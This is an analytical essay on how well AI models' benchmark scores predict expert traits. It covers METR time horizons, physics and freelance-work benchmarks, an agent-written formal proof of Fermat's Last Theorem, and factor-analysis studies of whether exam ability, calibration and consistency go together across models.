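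The model assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a worker's mistakes are concentrated in a few projects, the model underestimates how many projects she completes. In an extreme case, she gets every step right in nine projects out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. She still gets 90% of steps right, but she completes 90% of her projects instead of the 35% the model predicts.

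The model overestimates the chance of success if the work gets harder as it goes on, perhaps because an agent loses track of its earlier decisions. Repairs also may not be independent of the original errors, especially when an agent rereads its own work without feedback. Some steps matter much less than others. For example, an analyst who opens the wrong file usually loses only a minute.

Tests of single steps are therefore not enough to predict how a system will do on a whole project. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) examines what long tests add to matched short ones.

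### Physics problems in parts and as wholes

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, tested models on 71 unpublished physics challenges and on 190 simpler parts of them, called checkpoints. More than 50 physicists wrote the challenges based on their own research, and consider them about as hard as the warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. The answers are typically long formulas or precise numbers, which a model is unlikely to guess.

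GPT-5 did best, but solved only 5.7% of the full challenges on average, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Zhu and colleagues saw early promise on the separate checkpoints. The difference between checkpoint and full-challenge results isn't by itself evidence that models are especially bad at long work, because in the simple model, a system that solves each of three parts 40% of the time would solve all three only 6% of the time.

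By May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 30.6%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026). Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also built a system in which separate agents plan the work, do the calculations and check each result for faults. This system scored 31.4% using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 17.7% on its own. The system's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is less than one problem out of 70.

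One of the challenges has a public solution, and Hugging Face used it to find out where models go wrong. The challenge is to work out how well a method for detecting errors in a quantum computer performs at different levels of noise. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, got it right in only two of 40 attempts. In most of the other attempts, it answered that noise had no effect, which contradicts the problem. One of its formulas gave a probability of 25 when there was no noise, although a probability can't be greater than 1.

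When Gemini 3 Flash worked inside Hugging Face's system, it solved the problem in all 20 attempts. In the first set of attempts, the errors were not independent. Asking the model again usually produced the same mistake, whereas a simple check against the problem's conditions could expose it. But checking wasn't the system's only advantage, since it also wrote programs to go through about a million combinations of errors. The example is also unusually favourable. On the whole benchmark, the system raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 8.6% to 15.7%.

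Some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty answer keys. Physicists who reviewed six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* traced most of the supposedly wrong answers they audited to bad questions, reference answers or grading. Zhu and colleagues had their challenges reviewed in several stages, but they keep the solutions to 70 of the 71 private, which prevents models from memorising them and makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. The May scores are also too old to show how well the best current models perform. GPT-6 Astra has since solved 49 of the 50 unpublished problems in TheoPhysEval.

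### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it makes the estimate. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to the human time. The curve has the form

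P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

If h is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours when β is 1 and about 4 hours when β is 0.6.

If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, as in the step-error model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. A hospital would often care most about the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

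METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

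In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the times given for humans to complete the tasks in the new set are estimates.

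The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person's times typically differ from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

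Equal increases in the horizon also don't always reflect equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's results also suggest that an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been like a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six attempts. So a 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly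 how often it fails on those tasks. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of project every week may find it much more or much less dependable than the horizon suggests.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions, everything the worker needs and an automatic test of success. They require many steps that depend on one another, but they largely leave out the shifting circumstances and vague aims that the hospital's analyst faces. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, the agents' success rate also fell substantially when METR judged the result as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

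For the November update, METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them.

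AI companies' records of their own work also suggest a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal, Naam estimated the 80% horizon on these companies' real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

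The comparison probably makes the models look weaker than they are. Naam had to estimate their METR horizons from scores on a general index of AI ability. Some of the tasks employees give an agent may be impossible, a criticism Naam discusses. The human times also aren't directly comparable. METR's professionals are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the company's software could finish the same task much sooner. An agent could therefore have a shorter horizon at OpenAI without doing any worse. But this seems unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

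Agents also get help on longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't necessarily count against the agents, because a good junior colleague asks questions too. Answering a quick question also contributes much less than noticing that the agent has spent an hour on the wrong problem, but both would count as an intervention.

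### Projects that somebody would pay for

Other tests use the kind of work that clients and employers pay for. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, models produce finished work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the original results, they rated just under half of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the expert's.

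Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on only 2.5% of the projects. GDPval supplies detailed instructions and the necessary files, and requires one finished answer. A model could do well on such assignments and still fail at most freelance projects, which may involve unfamiliar software and many separate files.

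The gap has since narrowed a great deal. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 may be closer to the human level than 41.3% sounds, because if judges compared two equally good freelancers, each would match or beat the other only about half the time, or more often if ties were allowed. But a client would still receive work below the professional's standard on most projects, and the score doesn't measure how far below.

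*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to test AI agents on long professional work without human judges. It contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, collected with help from more than 250 specialists. Many of the tasks come from projects that took the specialists days or weeks. One task requires an agent to move a running cheetah from one video into a film of a different race by following the animal from frame to frame, cutting it out and matching the colours. Agents control a computer much as a person would, and a program compares their results with the specialists' work or a list of requirements.

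GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software was the best combination in the June 2026 results. It passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest, although it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The average pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1% across the main combinations of models and software. Newer models would probably do considerably better, judging by the rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index.

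Sun and colleagues had to reject projects that a program can't mark. One example they give is "design an RPG game with monsters", because nobody could check the result objectively. Reproducing an existing game is suitable, because a program can compare the copy with the original. But deciding what would make a new game good is a large part of a designer's job, so even a system with a perfect score might lack much of a designer's expertise.

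The research group Epoch AI instead judged models by the standard it expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from the group's work and none met that standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard, so the result may not apply to other employers. It is still useful evidence because it involves the latest models and people who know what good work on those tasks looks like.

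### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

AI systems have also completed some very long projects. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s after years of work, with help from Richard Taylor on the last part. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer had checked. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

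The step-error model helps explain how this was possible. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, it has practically no chance of getting them all right. But Lean rejects every invalid step, so the agent can try again. If it makes up to five independent attempts at each step, it will fail on only one step in 100,000 and complete the whole proof about 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent may get stuck on a difficult step in the same way every time. Even so, a reliable checker can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long proof without making the agent any more accurate at each attempt.

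Lean also removed most of the other difficulties of a project. The agents didn't have to decide what counted as success, because they knew they had finished when Lean accepted the whole proof of a correctly stated theorem. The mathematics didn't change while they worked. Wiles and the mathematicians he built on had already found the argument, so the agents had to fill in its details and translate it into Lean, which is much easier than discovering it.

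A formal proof may also not count as one long task under METR's definition. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different workers could do them at the same time. A formal proof divides into smaller results in a similar way, and Lean allows one agent to rely on another's result without rereading it. But the smaller results have to fit together and use the same definitions, so the agents and their director still had to coordinate a large and complicated project.

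It is harder to tell how much the human researcher contributed. One person can't have closely supervised dozens of agents for 11 days, so the agents must have done most of the work on their own. But the researcher could have saved days with a few decisions about how to divide the proof or when to give up on an approach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in the company's own research. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

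Human review can help a great deal even when there is no proof checker. In the simple model, an agent that gets 98% of steps right would complete a 100-step project only 13% of the time. Suppose a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps and sends back any faulty section until it is right. If she never misses a fault, the project will always succeed, and the agent will do only about 22% more work. But if she misses 30% of the faulty sections, the whole project will be right only about 52% of the time. A hospital that uses an agent for long projects would therefore still need people who know the work well enough to notice mistakes.

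## Do the expert traits go together across language models?

If a language model's exam score predicted the other expert traits, a hospital could skip a lot of testing and trust a high-scoring model to know its limits, catch mistakes and finish long projects. In people, exam marks are a modest guide to these traits. They could be a better or worse guide in models, and researchers can find out only by comparing many models.

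### How factor analysis works

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain it. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, looks for a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many tests. Suppose a large group of models took three exams and a test of calibration, with these invented correlations:

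| | Law | Medicine | Physics | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Medicine | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Physics | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Calibration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A researcher can combine the scores into one weighted total, choosing the weights so that the total accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This total is the first principal component. If n tests all correlate equally, at r, its share of the variation is

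share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For the three exams alone, the share is (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%. Three unrelated exams would still give 33%, so a percentage means little unless we know how many tests it covers.

With calibration included, the first component accounts for 86% of the variation in each exam but only 3% of the variation in calibration. Its overall figure of 65% across the four tests can therefore make it look like a more general ability than it is.

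People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Psychologists still disagree about what this factor is, and the correlations alone can't settle it. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, while Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

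### One dimension behind many exams

Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and had 591 left after removing near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names. They used the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in these scores, more than it does in people.

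Ilić and Gignac leave open whether this factor is intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a system has already learned. The difference matters to a hospital because a model that had only learned more would do better on every exam but might be no better at noticing its own mistakes.

Later studies also found a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. This factor explained between 59% of the variation in scores on a single benchmark (Humanity's Last Exam) and 89% (GPQA Diamond).

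Even abilities that are almost perfectly correlated can be worth measuring separately. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used 1,000 open models' answers to 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each model's ability in science and mathematics separately from its ability in the other subjects. The two correlated at 0.965, but treating them as separate predicted answers better than assuming a single ability. Someone who chose the top 50 models by total score for work that depends on scientific reasoning would miss about 11 of the 50 best models in science and mathematics.

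David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the general factor has become weaker. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he split the models by release date and used four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% for 2023 and early 2024, 80% for the middle of 2024, and 64% from September 2024 onwards.

The 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. Even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average with four models, because so few scores often line up by chance. A better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two earlier periods, where the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies having begun to build models with different strengths, such as reasoning at length or writing code.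 This is plausible, but seven models per period is still a small sample. The best models were also bunching near the top of the older benchmarks, which can shrink correlations, as studying only successful candidates does.

### Copies, sizes and release dates

Models are much less independent of one another than people are, because companies train them on overlapping text and many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few original models. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of model family and size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn in *AI Cartography* (2026) that counting related models as separate cases makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest families.

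Developers also build each model to beat the last one, often on the same benchmarks that researchers later analyse. Two traits can therefore be correlated simply because newer models score higher on both. In this invented example, each pair of numbers is a model's exam score followed by its calibration score, and higher is better for both.

| Year of release | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
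|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50, 60 | 50, 70 | 60, 60 | 60, 70 |
| 2026 | 70, 80 | 70, 90 | 80, 80 | 80, 90 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between exam score and calibration score is 0.8, but among models from the same year it is zero. A hospital replacing a 2024 model with a 2026 one would get better calibration along with the higher exam score, but it couldn't use exam scores to pick the better calibrated of two 2026 models.

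In real data, the general factor shrinks but doesn't disappear when researchers allow for release date. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After he subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for each model's number of parameters. Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models and linked about 40% of the variation in scores to size.

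Kearns's claim that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size seems too strong, since size accounted for only 47% of the differences between models on this factor. The factor also split into two factors of similar importance when Kearns rescaled the scores without adding size to the analysis, so its dominance depended partly on the scale used for the scores.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, reduced the effect of size by comparing only models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Most of the exam-like benchmarks still correlated above 0.7. But a test of social common sense correlated at only 0.2 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests. Three summarising tests also ranked the models quite differently. Zan and colleagues assume that people who are good at one such task are good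 at the others, but they didn't test any people. The models are also small and now old.

Adjusting for release date or size can also remove too much of the correlation. If larger models are better calibrated because they know more, adjusting for size would hide part of a real connection between knowledge and calibration. The full correlation is more useful for choosing among models of every age and size, while the smaller, adjusted one is more useful for choosing among the current leading models.

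### Traits that the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all the scores in these analyses measure correct answers, so they can't show whether calibration, consistency or error detection belong to the same factor. In the table of invented correlations, a researcher who never tested calibration would find that the first component explains 87% of the variance and would see no sign that anything was missing.

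The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed are a partial exception, because two of them, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, test agents. The general factor accounted for 70% of the variation in Terminal-Bench scores and 67% in τ-bench scores, about as much as in some of the question-answering tests. This is good evidence that models with higher exam scores also tend to do better on tasks with several steps, at least when the models compared vary widely. It is weaker evidence about projects that last for weeks, and it is no evidence about whether higher-scoring models are more consistent.

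Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with people. The models had to find the missing piece of a pattern in matrix puzzles, find hidden tokens without searching the same box twice, and work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Their combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks.

However, scores on the matrix puzzles with pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. These puzzles are the standard measure of people's ability to reason about new problems. A test can therefore be central to general ability in people but almost unrelated to the general factor in models, although ten models are too few to be sure.

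The token search also gave some evidence about consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the easy version with pictures three times and averaged 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so its score evidently varied widely between attempts. It scored 1 every time on the version with text.

### Accuracy and consistency across models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) is one of the larger studies of another trait, consistency. The researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions in five ways, then gave the originals and the rewordings to 34 models. Accuracy fell on the reworded questions, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among the smaller models, the more accurate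 ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

The negative correlation probably arises because some of the weakest models chose the same option every time. Six of them had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, which is what a model would get by answering this way. Rewording a question wouldn't change such a model's answer, so it would be perfectly consistent despite its low accuracy.

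The positive correlation is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers everything correctly is bound to be consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to separate consistency from accuracy in models that answer the same question in two languages. It compares consistency only between pairs of answers with the same number correct (both, one or neither). For example, a model that gives the same wrong date in English and Spanish counts as more consistent than one that gives two different wrong dates.

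This method is too strict for a hospital's purposes because it sets aside differences in how often models are right on Monday and wrong on Friday, which is the kind of inconsistency a hospital would worry about. It would be simpler to compare models of equal accuracy. The 34 models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so differences in accuracy could account for much of the 0.79.

*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) compares eleven models on several measures of stability. One model with a more advanced design gave less stable answers than its predecessors. Consistency and confidence also did not always go together, so two models could get similar overall robustness scores despite having opposite weaknesses. One model's results varied so much across six question sets that a different set could have changed its rank.

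### Confidence and error detection in eight models

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested several traits in the same eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, the models answered 24 questions, such as how many stations the New York subway has, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. In another, they answered 12 factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In two more tasks, they had to find errors in short arguments and in worked solutions. Oliveira left a fifth task out of the main conclusions because its questions needed more testing.

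The average score on the four tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with MMLU scores, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no connection to a very strong one. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 would give a model with an above-average MMLU score about a 72% chance of being above average on the four tasks. The chance would be 46% at the low end of the interval and 88% at the high end. Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that factor analysis and similar methods need many respondents, but Oliveira's eight models come from only about five families.

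The published scores also make it possible to calculate how the four tasks correlate with one another across the eight models.

| | Confidence on 12 facts | Errors in arguments | Errors in worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 24 questions | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Confidence on 12 facts | | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Errors in arguments | | | 0.48 |

These correlations average 0.18, compared with 0.82 among eight ordinary benchmarks in Krakauer's data. The two confidence tasks are negatively correlated. But with only eight models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of at least about 0.71 in either direction, and none of these is that strong. Short tests also give noisy scores, which push correlations towards zero. The table is a reason not to assume that the traits form a single factor, but it doesn't show that they are separate.

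Oliveira relies more on the results of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had the best score on the first confidence task, with 88 out of 100, and the worst on the second, with 41. The 47-point gap is hard to interpret because the two tasks use different scales. On the first, a model whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy would score 50. The second deducts points from models that state nearly the same confidence every time, and Oliveira set the thresholds for this after seeing the data. Without the deductions, Flash would have scored 60. The marking program also rejected at least one right answer because the answer included a physicist's middle initial.

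On the second task, Flash stated 100% confidence in eleven of its twelve answers and 95% in the other, so its confidence didn't help identify the wrong ones. On the first task, it tended to be more confident when it was right. So a good result on one test of confidence doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The same may be true of people. Among 69 volunteers, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy were no better at finding errors in arguments.

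Accuracy and calibration went together more closely among the fifteen models on Confidence Bench, but those models came from different generations, so release date could explain part of the connection.

### A strong correlation and an expert's level

Expert traits can go together across models even if no model has them all at an expert's level. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an exam and catch 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the errors in a set of prescriptions. The correlation is perfect, but the best model misses 70% of the errors, too many for a pharmacist to keep their job.

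Exam scores can also be nearly uncorrelated with a trait that every model has. Suppose every model on the market caught between 94% and 96% of the errors, and the small differences between them were due to luck. Exam scores would then have almost no correlation with error detection, but every model would be good at catching errors. A hospital could buy any of them with some confidence, even though factor analysis would find no general ability behind the two traits.

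To infer a trait from an exam score, a hospital therefore needs to know the usual level of the trait at that score and how much it varies among models with the same score. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation in the trait unexplained (1 − 0.8²), so a model can still fall well short of the usual level for its score. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current Omniscience test of specialist knowledge but completed far fewer question families in Humanity's First Exam than GPT-6.2 Astra.

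Factor analysis can't show how well an expert would score either. It uses only the differences between models, so adding 20 points to every model's score would leave the correlations unchanged. Oliveira's study and the one by Haznitrama and colleagues included people, but as a general comparison group. Neither study tested practising specialists on the work of their own profession.
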